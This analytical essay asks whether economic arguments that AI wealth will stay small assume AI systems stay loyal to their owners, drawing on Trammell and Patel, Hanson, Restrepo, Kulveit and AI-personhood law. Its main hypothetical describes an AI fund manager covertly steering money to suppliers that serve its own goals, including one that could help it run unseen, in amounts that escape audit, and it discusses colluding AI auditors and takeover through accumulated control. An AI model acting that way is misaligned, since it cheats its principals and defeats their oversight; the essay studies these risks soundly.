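# Do economic arguments that AI wealth will stay limited assume that AI systems stay loyal to their owners?

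## Economic reasons to expect AI systems to stay poor

Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether AI systems could grow rich in their own right. The worry is that an AI system that does valuable work could lawfully earn money, save part of it and invest the savings. If it invested better than people do, its share of the economy would rise year after year. Suppose a group of AI systems starts with a thousandth of everyone else's wealth, and its wealth grows by 20 per cent a year while everyone else's grows by 3 per cent. The group would be as rich as everyone else combined after about 45 years.

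In his blog essay *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson calls it a well-known concern that AI systems could grow rich. He reasons that AI systems use real resources, so somebody has to pay for their work, and under some arrangements of markets and property the systems could save that pay and eventually together control most capital. (Capital is the stock of things that produce income, such as factories, data centres and land, and the money that buys them.) *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, a 2026 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, lists a similar danger among the risks of giving AI systems legal rights: a highly capable system could use the power to own property, sign contracts and control companies to gather wealth or political power at everyone else's expense. People who fear an AI takeover, in which AI systems decide what happens and humans no longer can, see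 AI systems getting rich as one way it could happen.

Sceptics reply that economic forces make it hard for AI systems to become rich. An economic boundedness argument is any argument from economics that the wealth AI systems control for their own ends will stay small. The definition includes "for their own ends" because a bank's AI system may direct billions of dollars and still be poor in this sense if every dollar goes where the bank wants.

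### The reasons offered

The simplest reason is that a company that owns an AI system also owns what the system earns. If a robot taxi takes in 300 dollars in fares in a day, the money goes into the taxi company's account, and the taxi has no account of its own. Some economists even assign all the income that robots produce to the people who own them.

Competition among copies is supposed to keep pay down. Anyone with the right to run a capable AI system can run a thousand copies of it, so copies are not scarce. If running a translation system costs 50 cents an hour in electricity and computing, a copy that charged 5 dollars an hour would lose the job to one that charged 51 cents. The first copy would earn nothing, and the second would have one cent an hour left to save.

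AI systems are also not legal persons in England or the United States, so they cannot own a house or the money in a bank account. If a trading program makes a million dollars, the money belongs to whoever opened the brokerage account.

Demand and physical inputs limit what any investor, however clever, can gain. Profits need customers with money to spend, and production needs land, metals, power and time. An AI system that spots an underpriced copper mine can buy it, but its bids then push up the price of the next one, and opening a new mine takes years whoever is in charge.

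Finally, audits catch theft, and courts can order thieves to return the money. Firms check their books against bank statements, and outside auditors check them again. An AI bookkeeper that wired 2 million dollars to an unexplained account would leave a bank record, and the firm could recover the money and switch the bookkeeper off.

### A fund of 100 million dollars

In economics, an agent acts on behalf of a person or firm, called the principal. For example, a chief executive is an agent of the shareholders. Here the principal is usually the owner or operator of an AI system, and the AI system is the agent.

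An agent is loyal if it acts for the principal's interests even when it could get away with doing otherwise. A cashier who never steals while a camera covers the till might be loyal or just careful, and the shop finds out which when the camera breaks. A disloyal AI system would use resources for ends its principal does not share if it could do so safely, but it may behave perfectly for as long as it cannot. A system can also be loyal to its owner without being good for humanity, for example if it faithfully manages a drug cartel's money.

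A firm might keep 100 million dollars in an investment fund and put an AI system in charge of it. The system picks the investments and hires the outside suppliers: brokers, data vendors, researchers and a company that rents out computing power. The table gives invented figures for one year, in millions of dollars, first for a system that serves the firm and then for one that quietly favours suppliers whose growth or work advances the system's own goals.

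| | Serves the firm | Favours its own suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Fund at start of year | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Investment income | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Cost of running the AI system | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Payments to outside suppliers | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Fund at end of year | 106.0 | 105.0 |
| Property in the AI system's name | 0 | 0 |
| Money steered to ends the firm does not share | 0 | 1.0 |

Both systems invest equally well, but the second pays its suppliers an extra million, in amounts small enough to pass as ordinary variation in price. Some of the money goes to a computing company that asks few questions about what its customers run, which could later help a system run where the firm cannot see it. Some goes to a research contractor whose work interests the system but does nothing for the firm. The suppliers deliver real services, and a contract supports every invoice. The firm's accountants would see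 every line of the table except the last, and a return of 5 per cent when 6 was possible would look to them like a slightly weak year.

The missing million is an agency rent, which is what an agent gets beyond the minimum needed to secure its work because the principal cannot see or control everything it does. The minimum here is the $200,000 it costs to run the system. A human fund manager might take such a rent as extra pay or less work. The AI system takes it as some control over where the firm's money goes, and it needs no salary to do that.

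This is why the difference between legal title and control matters so much to the argument. Title is legal ownership of a thing, and control is the power to decide what happens to it. The firm holds title to the fund in both columns, and the suppliers hold title to the money once they are paid. The AI system never holds title to any of it. Someone who measured AI wealth by title would record zero for both systems and conclude that humans as a group had lost little, because the computing company's owners gain roughly what the firm's shareholders lose. But the second system controlled a million dollars for its own ends in a single year.

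### What the law allows

The current law on whether AI systems can own property is fairly clear, at least in the two countries where the question has drawn most attention. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the official body that recommends law reform in England and Wales, starts from the fact that AI has no legal personality. Legal personality is a bundle of rights and obligations that a legal system can grant to any entity, commonly including the ability to own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued. Companies have it, as do some temples in India and a river in New Zealand. The Commission discussed extending it to some AI systems as a "perhaps radical" option but made no proposal. It doubted that any current system was advanced enough, and its list of objections included the complexity of letting an AI system hold funds and assets to pay claims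 against it. It also expected the option to come up more often as the technology advances.

A year later the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an expert group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, took the same starting point. In its final statement on AI harms, dated 7 July 2026, the taskforce reasons that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot themselves be liable, so responsibility has to fall on people and companies, according to the law firm Freshfields. An AI system also cannot owe duties in its own right, according to SCL's summary, *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*.

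United States law does not recognise AI systems as persons either, and four states (Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee) have banned AI personhood, according to AI Frontiers. The newest ban, Tennessee's, became law in April 2026 and excludes artificial intelligence, computer algorithms and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code, according to FastDemocracy's page on House Bill 849. A Missouri bill would deny AI systems any form of legal personhood, according to the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746*. Several of the recent bills expressly bar AI systems from owning property or holding corporate office. The bans change little for now, since AI systems had no such rights to lose. Their main effect is to stop judges from granting AI systems personhood through case law.

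The legal barrier to AI systems owning property is a policy that a legislature could reverse. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have argued that advanced AI systems should perhaps be able to own property and make contracts, partly because a court can't fine a party that owns nothing.

The bans on AI personhood leave open whether an AI system may run a company, which is itself a legal person and can own property. John Nay, the founder of a legal AI company called Norm Ai, argued in 2023 that several American states do not clearly prohibit a company run by an AI agent with no person in charge. In July 2026 he and Delaware's Secretary of State announced a plan to give such companies formal legal status. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes an "artificial intelligence company" that would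 hold and dispose of property in its own name, at the direction of an AI agent that manages its daily affairs. Its single member, either a human or another company, would have to keep it adequately capitalised but would otherwise be liable for its debts only in cases of fraud or wilful lawbreaking.

The plan has many safeguards. A committee that includes the state's Attorney General and the Chief Justice of its Supreme Court would decide which companies to admit to a trial scheme. Each company would have to log its activities and disclose what it is to the parties it deals with. Officials could suspend it or ask a court to dissolve it, and it could not be a bank. The bill is not yet law and awaits the return of the Delaware legislature in January 2027, according to Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a law firm's commentary. Critics have mostly attacked the liability shield. Christopher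 Bruner, a professor of business law, told WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* that there was no overarching regulatory plan for the fallout, and the chairman of the US House Oversight Committee made a similar complaint in a letter to Delaware's governor.

Placing the 100 million dollar fund inside a Delaware company of this kind would hardly change the table. The company would hold title to the fund, the firm would own the company as its member, and the AI system would still own nothing. But no board or human manager would oversee the AI system's daily running of the business, and a log would replace much of the supervision that colleagues now provide. AI Frontiers concedes that, even without new law, a sufficiently powerful AI system might amass wealth with no legal status.

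### The question in dispute

All five reasons hold for the system in the first column of the table, and they need little defense. A loyal manager hands the returns to the owner, so the audits find nothing missing.

The second system is a harder case. Copper and electricity are scarce no matter who buys them, so the limits on demand and physical inputs seem to apply to it as they would to anyone. But the firm did not keep the extra million even though it owned the fund, and the rule that AI systems cannot hold property had no effect because the system did not need to hold any. Competition among copies has already pushed the system's running cost down to 200,000 dollars. Whether competition would also reduce the million depends on whether the firm can find out that another system would have left it richer, and on whether that other system is any more loyal.

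Audits and courts are designed to deal with agents who cheat, so they are the most promising of the five reasons here. But they work best on payments with no business purpose, and these payments all have one. The firm would have to show why its system chose one supplier over another. The Law Commission warns that finding out why an AI system acted as it did will probably require expensive expert evidence. It also warns that trade secrets may block access to the relevant data, and that there may be no answer that experts can extract.

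Critics of the economic boundedness argument conclude that it assumes, without stating it, that AI systems are like the first one, and so takes for granted the loyalty that people worried about AI takeover doubt. Its defenders can answer that economists built principal-agent theory for self-interested agents. On that basis, Hanson expects AI systems' agency rents to grow only about as fast as the value of their work. Which of the five reasons still hold for the second system, and are they enough to keep the amount it takes small?

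## How to tell whether an argument assumes loyalty

A reader can test whether an economic reason depends on loyal AI by supposing that the AI system is disloyal and asking whether the reason would still limit what the system can accumulate. If it would not, the reason depends on loyalty. This disloyalty test does not require believing that AI systems are disloyal.

The rule that a fund's income belongs to its owner fails the test, because it did not stop the disloyal manager of the $100 million fund from diverting a million dollars. Copper's scarcity passes because it limits a disloyal buyer as much as a loyal one.

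An argument that relies on audits passes the test only if the auditor is honest. A firm that trusts an AI system with 100 million dollars may well use another AI system to check the books, and the checker could be a copy of the manager or share its goals. It therefore makes sense to run the test twice, first with only the manager disloyal and then with the auditors and advisers disloyal too. If a reason holds in the first case but fails when the auditor is also disloyal, it depends on a loyal enforcer.

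A reason can also pass the test but make little difference. For example, an audit might stop the manager from taking 50 million dollars in a year but fail to detect the loss of one million.

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, ask a similar question about teams of AI agents in which a supervising agent hands out subtasks and combines the results. The other agents know things the supervisor does not, but this does no harm while their incentives match the supervisor's, because they then report truthfully. When the incentives differ, the result is "agency loss", the gap between the outcome the principal intended and what the system does, which in the fund was the missing million.

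### What economic arguments do with loyalty

An economic argument can assume that AI agents are loyal, describe limits that apply even to disloyal agents, or give a reason to expect loyalty. Only the first kind restates an alignment assumption, which is the assumption that AI systems will pursue the goals people intend.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel assume that AI systems stay loyal to their owners. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that the rich pull ever further ahead because they save more and earn higher returns, and they ask what happens to inequality once machines can do all the work. They argue that the share of income paid to "robot-owners" would rise to 100%, and that nearly everything would end up with the people who were richest at the start, or with their heirs. Even the entrepreneurs of this future are "pieces of capital, owned and passed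 down". The conclusion would fail if an AI entrepreneur kept part of the profits for its own ends. Trammell and Patel do not argue that this won't happen, because their subject is how people divide wealth among themselves. They do remark that AI agents may be much easier than people to bind to a given policy, but only while discussing how the rich could constrain their heirs.

Hanson's argument in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* allows for disloyal agents but limits what they can gain. He notes that economists' models of agency usually assume perfectly rational agents and typically find modest agency rents. If that result carries over to AI systems, a disloyal system stays fairly poor even if it seeks wealth. The size of these rents matters because, as Carlier and Davidson observe in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*, they might let AI agents build up wealth and influence.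 The legal scholar Noam Kolt also starts from principal-agent economics in *Governing AI Agents* (2026), and adds the common law of agency, the court-made rules on people who act for others.

A common reason to expect loyalty is that buyers drop agents that cheat them. Suppose two companies sell AI fund managers, and one returns 6 per cent to its clients while the other returns 5. Clients would leave the second company, and developers would learn to build systems that pass on the full return. This assumes that clients can compare the two returns.

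The same pressure from buyers could instead make a disloyal system behave well to keep their business. That good behavior would last only while buyers could detect misconduct. This pressure limits a disloyal system without making it loyal, so anyone who argues from customer pressure should say which effect they mean.

### Counting loyalty twice

A short calculation shows why it matters what an economic argument does with loyalty. Let M be the statement that the AI systems are disloyal. Let A be the statement that AI systems come to hold decisive wealth for their own ends, meaning enough that people could no longer overrule them. They could hold it through control, without title to any of it. The probability of A is

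P(A) = P(M) × P(A|M) + P(not M) × P(A|not M)

where P(A|M) is the probability that AI systems gain decisive wealth if they are disloyal, and P(A|not M) is the probability that they gain it even though they are loyal.

As an illustration, suppose P(M) is 0.2, P(A|M) is 0.5, and the part of the formula for loyal systems is zero. Some critics would dispute the zero, because they doubt that loyal AI would keep wealth in human hands. With these numbers, the risk is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 per cent. If alignment researchers then report good news and P(M) falls to 0.1, the risk falls to 5 per cent.

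The claim that returns go to owners should not lower the risk below 5 per cent, because it assumes that the AI systems are loyal. In a thousand equally likely futures, the systems would be disloyal in 100 and gain decisive wealth in 50 of those. Returns reliably go to owners in the 900 futures where the systems are loyal, but this does not remove any of the 50 bad futures. A sceptic who halved the risk again to 2.5 per cent because returns go to owners would be counting loyalty twice, first in the 10 per cent chance of disloyalty and then in the economic argument.

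A constraint that limits the wealth of even disloyal AI systems does lower the risk. If better auditing cut P(A|M) from 0.5 to 0.2, AI systems would gain decisive wealth in only 20 of the 100 disloyal futures. The overall risk would then be 2 per cent, lower than the sceptic's false figure.

A reason to expect loyalty lowers P(M), but an estimate of P(M) may already account for it. For example, an expert who puts P(M) at 0.1 may have considered that developers lose money when customers distrust their products. If so, someone who then cuts the figure to 0.05 for that reason counts it twice.

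The risk also depends on which disloyal systems the market removes. In the starting figures, P(M) is 0.2 and the risk is 10 per cent. Suppose half of P(M) comes from clumsy systems, which have a 0.2 chance of gaining decisive wealth, and half from careful ones, which have a 0.8 chance. The average chance is still 0.5. If customers notice and reject every clumsy system, P(M) falls to 0.1, but the remaining disloyal systems are all careful, so the risk is 0.1 × 0.8, or 8 per cent. It would be 5 per cent if the mix of clumsy and careful systems had stayed the same.

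### A provisional sorting

The table applies the disloyalty test to the five reasons for expecting AI systems to stay poor and to the arguments about agency rents and buyers.

| Reason | What happens if the AI system is disloyal | Provisional result |
|---|---|---|
| Owners receive what their AI systems earn | Owners receive what the system passes on | Needs loyalty |
| Competition among copies keeps pay near running cost | Open pay stays low, but hidden takings are not pay | Does not need loyalty, but limits only open pay |
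| AI systems cannot own property | The system can use property that others own, unless someone stops it | Needs a loyal enforcer |
| Demand and physical inputs are scarce | They stay scarce for every investor | Does not need loyalty |
| Audits and courts recover stolen money | They work if the auditors and officials want them to | Needs a loyal enforcer |
| Agency rents are modest | The models already assume self-interest, but someone has to enforce the contracts | Needs a loyal enforcer, but not a loyal agent |
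| Buyers drop agents that cheat them | It works if someone honest can detect the cheating and a better agent is on sale | Needs a loyal enforcer |

Competition among copies is the hardest argument to classify. The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) derives a similar result for human workers in a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), where computers can do all economically valuable work. Wages there approach what the computing power needed to do the same job would earn in its best alternative use. If the computing power that could replace a bookkeeper would earn 2 dollars an hour elsewhere, the bookkeeper ends up earning about 2 dollars an hour.

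The same kind of competition should hold down whatever an AI system openly charges, whether or not the system is loyal. But competition limits prices that buyers can see, and the missing million was never part of the price the disloyal fund manager charged the firm.

Restrepo also finds that the share of income paid to human labour approaches zero, so nearly all income would come from computing power and other capital. If AI systems manage that capital, they handle more money, and their loyalty matters more.

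Scarce inputs clearly pass the test, but they do little to keep the AI systems' share small. A shortage of copper slows the growth of human fortunes too, so the AI systems' share can rise even while total wealth grows slowly. Owning the scarce things would not give people much protection either, at least for a while. Trammell and Patel put the share of world income that goes to owners of natural resources at about 5 per cent. On that figure, people who kept every mine, field and oil well but lost control of everything else would receive only that 5 per cent. Trammell and Patel think the share may stay low for a long time, though they presume it would approach 100 per cent if solar panels and robot factories eventually filled the world.

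Four of the seven reasons depend on a loyal enforcer. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit (2026), in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, notes that a property right is often a row in a database that a state or a company runs. The state backs that row with its power to use force, its capacity to monitor, and its will to act. Economic models usually take this backing for granted, which is reasonable while people run the database and the courts. If AI systems come to run them, an argument that relies on enforcement also relies on the loyalty of those systems.

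### When a conditional argument becomes circular

It is not circular to argue that if AI systems stay loyal, their owners will keep the returns. This may well be true, and it would be useful to a finance ministry that wants to know whom to tax. The argument becomes circular when someone drops the "if" and uses it to tell a person who doubts that AI systems will be loyal that the systems will stay poor, because it then assumes the loyalty that the person doubts.

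Philosophers say an argument begs the question when it assumes the point in dispute. *Begging the Question* (Sparkes, 1966) traces the phrase to the practice of debate. A debater who asserts a premise is asking the opponent to grant it, and the argument can succeed only if both sides accept its premises. The philosopher David Sanford, in another article called *Begging the Question*, noted that whether an argument begs the question usually depends on the beliefs of the person it is aimed at.

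An argument can assume loyalty through a single word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of someone who argues that capital punishment is wrong because it is murder. Everyone agrees that murder is wrong, but defenders of capital punishment deny that it is murder, and the argument gives them no reason to change their minds. Calling an AI system "capital" can assume the disputed point in the same way. Everyone agrees that the income from a hammer goes to its owner. But an AI fund manager, unlike a hammer, can send money to a supplier it likes, so calling it capital does not show that its owner will receive the income.

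An argument that would otherwise be circular can work if there is independent evidence for its premise. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, all the members of a committee are former pupils of Eton, an English school. Fortesque is on the committee, so he must have gone to Eton. If the only way to learn that all the members went to Eton is to check each of them, somebody has to check Fortesque first, and the argument adds nothing. But if a bylaw admits only former Eton pupils, we can know the premise without checking Fortesque, and the argument works.

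The claim that all the fund's income reaches the firm is like the premise about the committee. If the firm believes this claim only because it trusts the manager, it can't use the claim to show that the manager is trustworthy. An outside bank that paid the income straight to the firm, before the manager could touch it, would serve the same purpose as the bylaw.

Conditional reasoning does no harm when writers do it openly. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists assumptions that he thinks Trammell and Patel leave unstated, including that humans remain the main holders of capital and that governments and markets keep respecting private property indefinitely. He grants that their conclusion follows if all of them hold, but argues that several are implausible. He then accepts them for the sake of argument so that he can discuss taxes and inequality in the rest of the post. Trammell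 and Patel are less consistent. They write that they only want to explore what follows from Piketty's model in an automated world, but they also forecast in their subtitle that he is "probably right about the future".

Kulveit makes the same distinction. He accepts a narrow model that states its assumptions and where it applies, but objects when people present such a model as a forecast. He imagines an analysis that rests on ten assumptions, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right and each able to overturn the result if wrong. The chance that all ten hold is only 0.6 per cent. That calculation treats the assumptions as independent, but some of them are probably correlated. For instance, courts that respect human property seem more likely to survive if AI systems are loyal. The true figure could therefore be much higher than 0.6 per cent, though no higher than 60 per cent.

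Some economic conclusions don't need these assumptions. A commenter on *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* replied that predictions of explosive growth, or of a shrinking share of income for human workers, still hold despite Kulveit's objections. That seems right, because a factory can double its output regardless of who controls the proceeds. The economic boundedness argument is more vulnerable to these objections because it is about who ends up with the proceeds.

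Critics of the economists can beg the question as well. Someone who dismisses audits because a disloyal AI system would get around any of them has set P(A|M) close to 1 without giving a reason, and economists such as Hanson dispute that. An economist can avoid the same mistake by granting, for the sake of argument, that the system is disloyal and then showing that it would stay poor. The philosopher John Locke described arguments that start from an opponent's concessions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts them as acceptable. If the economist succeeds, the two sides no longer have to agree about loyalty, because the limits would keep disloyal systems poor and loyal ones would hand the returns to their owners.

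## The case that the argument assumes loyal AI

The charge of assuming loyalty applies most clearly to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Its conclusion about who will end up with the wealth holds only if AI systems hand over what they earn to their owners. The assumption is easy to miss because it enters at a step economists treat as bookkeeping.

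### Why robot-owners would receive all the income

Production has so far needed both capital and labour. Trammell and Patel give the example that, as long as people have only two hands, a third hammer is less useful than the first two, so the income from owning a hammer falls as hammers pile up. Workers gain because hands are worth more when tools are plentiful. In an economy with only these two inputs, capital and labour are gross complements if adding capital lowers capital's share of total income, and gross substitutes if it raises that share.

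Piketty believed that capital and labour had been gross substitutes for centuries, so the rich could grow richer relative to everyone else just by saving. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. Capital's share of income in rich countries has historically moved between 20 and 40 per cent, and they cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States.

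Full automation would change this. Trammell and Patel use the term for a world where capital is abundant and machines could make every good and service, or a close substitute for it. For example, a workshop might have workers who each produce 100 dollars' worth of goods a day and robots that can do exactly the same job. With 100 workers and 100 robots, half of the income comes from robots, and with 9,900 robots the share rises to 99 per cent. Each worker still earns 100 dollars a day, but together the workers receive only 10,000 of the million dollars the workshop produces daily. As the number of robots grows, the share of income that goes to their owners approaches 100 per cent.

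Trammell is not certain that this will happen. In a conversation recorded in June 2026 with Patel and Alex Imas, who directs work on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, he said that capital's share could even fall if people quickly had all the automated goods they wanted and spent their money on human performers instead. He expects new kinds of automated goods to prevent this, though he thinks it could go either way. Which outcome occurs depends on what people want to buy, and either would leave open whether the robots' income reaches their owners.

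### The variable that growth models leave out

Growth economists write total output as

Y = F(K, L)

where K is the amount of capital, L is the amount of labour, and F is the production function, the rule that turns inputs into output. In a competitive market, a unit of capital earns r, the extra output that one more unit would produce, and a worker earns w, the extra output from one more worker. If doubling both inputs doubles output, the two kinds of income add up to the whole:

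Y = rK + wL

The economist then assigns rK to whoever owns K. The function has no term for an AI system that keeps part of rK for its own ends.

Such a variable is easy to add. Let d be the diversion rate, the share of income from human-owned capital that AI agents turn to their own ends each year. Owners then receive (1 − d)rK. If d were 10 per cent in the workshop with 9,900 robots, the AI systems in charge would divert 99,000 dollars a day, almost ten times what all the human workers earn. Capital's share of income would still be 99 per cent, whatever the value of d.

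A growth model of this kind therefore can't be evidence about loyalty. If capital's share reached 99 per cent, Trammell and Patel would have been right about substitution, but we would still have to observe what AI systems do with money to estimate d.

Leaving d out is usually sensible. Growth models also tend to ignore embezzlement by human managers, and they can still explain why some countries are richer than others. But the omission becomes a problem when K includes the AI system that runs the farm as well as the tractor, because d is zero for a tractor and may not be for the system.

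Trammell and Patel expect AI systems to do the investing, and they reason that everyone with the same budget will get equally good advice. In a note, they allow that private knowledge may help some investors do better for a while, and they imagine an automated version of the trading firm Jane Street. They let the quality of advice vary, but they assume that the AI systems giving it always work for the client.

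Another note describes a state that owns all the capital and leaves production to competing AI entrepreneurs. People would vote and decide what to consume, but would make no decisions about production, and they "would (hopefully) receive cash periodically". Trammell and Patel thus concede that the payments are not certain, though their doubt may be about the state rather than the entrepreneurs. Elsewhere they warn that a ruling elite could suppress revolutions more easily with a robotic military that obeys its commands. That danger comes from the elite and assumes that the robots are loyal.

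### The same step with computing power

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a similar result from different premises. He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, or else its price rises without limit. Supplementary work, such as arts and crafts, can stay fixed while everything else grows. He assumes that AGI arrives and that computing power grows without limit. He then proves that computers eventually take on all bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. In simplified form, output becomes

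Y = A(Q + H) + N

where Q is the economy's computing power and A is the output from one unit of it. H is the computing power that would replace the people who compete with machines, and N is what other people produce in the jobs left to them. H and N have ceilings and Q does not, so computing power's share of income approaches 100 per cent.

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, and that the economy's computers could eventually perform 10^54. Even at 10^18 each, ten billion brains would perform 10^28 operations a second, or one part in 10^26 of what the computers could perform.

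The theorem gives the share of income earned by computing power. Restrepo then writes that most income will go to the owners of computing resources, which again assumes that owners receive what their property earns. His argument also depends on loyalty at an earlier step, because he assumes that the economy uses its computing power to produce as much as possible. An AI system that ran a data centre and spent a tenth of the machines' time on its own projects would violate that assumption.

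Restrepo's examples of bottleneck work include decision making, national security and policing. He gives judicial work as an example of supplementary work, which people might keep. In such an economy, a human judge could order an AI system to return stolen money, but would depend largely on other AI systems to carry out the order. Restrepo suggests sharing the income from computing power through a universal income or public ownership. Both policies would work only if somebody could collect the money.

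### What the critics object to

Mowshowitz lists eight conditions for Trammell and Patel's conclusion in *Dos Capital* and marks four of them as implicit. Two of these four concern human ownership and private property. The other two are that the universe continues to support humanity, and that people keep control of their decisions and invest sensibly in a world where AI systems outmatch them.

The condition about sensible investment most obviously depends on loyal AI. People who don't understand the market can still invest well if they have an honest adviser who does, and most people with pensions already rely on this. If the adviser serves other ends, the client can follow every recommendation and still get slightly weak returns, like the firm in the earlier example. The condition about property depends on more than loyal AI, because governments run entirely by people have often confiscated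 property.

Mowshowitz also argues that AI systems seeking the best returns would earn them, and so would end up with all the capital if the law let them own any. He finds it funny that Trammell and Patel treat charitable trusts as a growing holder of wealth but not AI systems. The comparison is a good one, because a trust has no owner to spend its money and can grow for centuries if its trustees keep saving. Trammell and Patel expect the share of income going to foundations and trusts to rise, especially those that commit to spending slowly. If an AI system were the trustee, it would control more and more wealth without owning any.

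Some people would welcome AI systems owning property. Filan (2026), in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, interviews one who thinks it would give those systems a reason to keep everyone's property secure.

Mowshowitz writes that he sees no path to the scenario even if researchers solve alignment in every sense. His case against Trammell and Patel therefore goes beyond the charge that they assume loyal AI, and a reader could accept that charge while rejecting the rest of his case.

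Ben Thompson raises the question of control more briefly in *AI and the Human Condition*, an article in his technology newsletter Stratechery. He finds it odd that AI could become so capable and yet remain under human control and under property law as people understood it in 2025. He considers a future in which people lose control of AI more realistic. But this is one of several reasons he gives for scepticism, and he spends much more of the article arguing that people will go on wanting things made by other people. He also gives no argument for why capability should end control, even though shareholders often control executives who know far more about the business than they do.

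In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, Kulveit objects to the standard division of inputs to production into capital, which people can own, and labour, which they cannot. A tractor counts as capital because it makes few decisions and cannot learn a new job, while a farmer counts as labour. AI systems might multiply like machines, learn like farmers and act for themselves. Kulveit points out that slave economies already blurred the line, since it is unclear whether to count slaves as labour or as capital. Slave-owners legally owned people who had purposes of their own, and ownership did not make those people loyal.

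Economists normally assume that production ultimately serves human wants, and that a company's profit matters because people eventually spend it. Kulveit also argues that if AI systems owned capital and had goals, their spending on those goals should probably count as consumption too. By that definition, the extra million that the disloyal fund manager paid its favoured suppliers would be consumption, even though the firm's accountants recorded it as a cost.

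### Which conclusions fail

The commenter who defended forecasts of fast growth and a shrinking labour share had asked Kulveit for clear examples of models whose conclusions fail. Kulveit replied that he had not wanted to dissect individual pieces, but he pointed to a paper by the economist Daron Acemoglu and to Trammell's essay, and said that both rest on unlikely implicit assumptions. He gave Acemoglu's assumptions roughly a one in a thousand chance of holding, and Trammell's one in a hundred. These estimates don't show which conclusions depend on the assumptions.

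For Trammell and Patel's essay, it is possible to work this out one conclusion at a time.

| Conclusion | If AI systems divert income |
|---|---|
| Capital's share of income approaches 100 per cent | Still follows |
| Poor countries stop catching up with rich ones | Still follows, because their advantage was cheap labour |
| The richest and most patient savers end up with nearly everything | Fails if the diverted wealth becomes large |
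| A steep tax on capital limits inequality | Limits inequality among people, but may miss diverted wealth |

Without the assumption that AI systems stay loyal to their owners, the conclusions about how much capital earns still hold, but those about who gets the earnings become doubtful. The doubtful conclusions include the one a sceptic would need to argue that AI systems will stay poor.

Kulveit gives a figure of one in a hundred for Trammell's essay. That is about the chance that nine independent assumptions would all be right if each had a 60 per cent chance, which is the chance he uses in his illustration with ten assumptions.

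Correlation between the ten assumptions can make it much more likely that all of them hold. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that AI systems are loyal. If they are, each assumption has a 90 per cent chance of holding, and if they are not, each has a 15 per cent chance. Each assumption still has a 60 per cent chance overall (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15), but the chance that all ten hold is about 21 per cent, which is 35 times the 0.6 per cent that Kulveit gets. Almost all of that 21 per cent comes from the futures with loyal AI, because the chance that all ten hold if AI is disloyal is less than one in a hundred million.

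Assumptions can also make each other less likely, in which case even 0.6 per cent is too high. Kulveit gives the example of economists who expect comparative advantage to keep human work valuable while treating AI as capital that anyone can copy. Comparative advantage is the principle that even a worse worker is worth hiring, because the better worker's time is scarce. If a company can cheaply start another copy of the better worker, that time is no longer scarce, and the worse worker's pay could fall below what a person needs to live.

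Multiplying probabilities also measures only how likely an argument is to work. Its conclusion could be true for another reason. Even if Trammell and Patel are wrong that AI systems will be loyal, people might still keep most wealth because it would be hard for disloyal systems to steal without detection.

### What Trammell and Patel can say in reply

Trammell and Patel write about rich and poor people, rich and poor countries, and parents and children. They don't try to show that AI systems will stay poor, and they say they won't try to combine Piketty's lessons with every other thought about AGI. The topics listed for Trammell's interview in Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality* are similar, and include family dynasties and autocracies. Someone studying how wealth is divided among people can reasonably assume that people will still have it.

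*On Owning Galaxies* criticizes the idea that today's investors will own the distant future. A commenter responding to it defends this kind of economic work on similar grounds. The commenter grants that nobody gets anything if AI is misaligned, and that property rights may not survive. But AI systems might also keep following their developers' specifications much as they do now, and then it would matter who owns what. This argument states its condition openly and is not circular.

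The defence applies better to the essay than to some uses of it. A sceptic who cites the rising share of robot-owners as a reason not to worry about AIs accumulating wealth leaves out the essay's condition, though the essay's forecasts make it easy to omit.

Patel later raised the matter himself. In the June 2026 conversation, he suggested that competition might favour AI systems, or firms containing them, that save the most and keep seeking more resources, much as evolution selected for human drives. He stressed that he did not mean a catastrophe in which AI systems kill everyone. Imas answered that he saw no reason to expect a fully autonomous AI with its own welfare to prefer dealing with humans. He then discussed whether people's preference for human company would last.

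Trammell was explaining what rich people will buy. He argued that a person who always wants more capital, perhaps to explore the universe, will save more than one who is soon satisfied, and will eventually hold most of the wealth. This reasoning does not depend on the saver being human. An AI system that controlled some wealth and always had a use for more would have the same advantage. Growth economics predicts that its share of wealth would rise unless something stopped it from getting or keeping the initial wealth.

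Trammell also said he thinks the practice of trusting only humans as legislators, judges and jurors is transitional, because more efficient political systems run by AI would probably win out. If he is right, the legal title that keeps wealth in human hands will eventually depend on AI officials too. Imas said in the same conversation that none of their models include any political economy. He was talking about how voters react to unemployment, but that omission also covers the courts and governments that enforce property rights.

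### Models that treat AI systems as agents

Economists do not have to model AI as property. Kulveit names the University of Virginia economist Anton Korinek as the leading example of someone who avoids the mistakes Kulveit describes. A 2018 talk by Korinek begins with an observer from another galaxy watching humans and machines interact on Earth. The observer wonders whether people control the little black boxes they keep checking or the boxes control them, and concludes that humans and machines are two kinds of moderately intelligent entity living in symbiosis.

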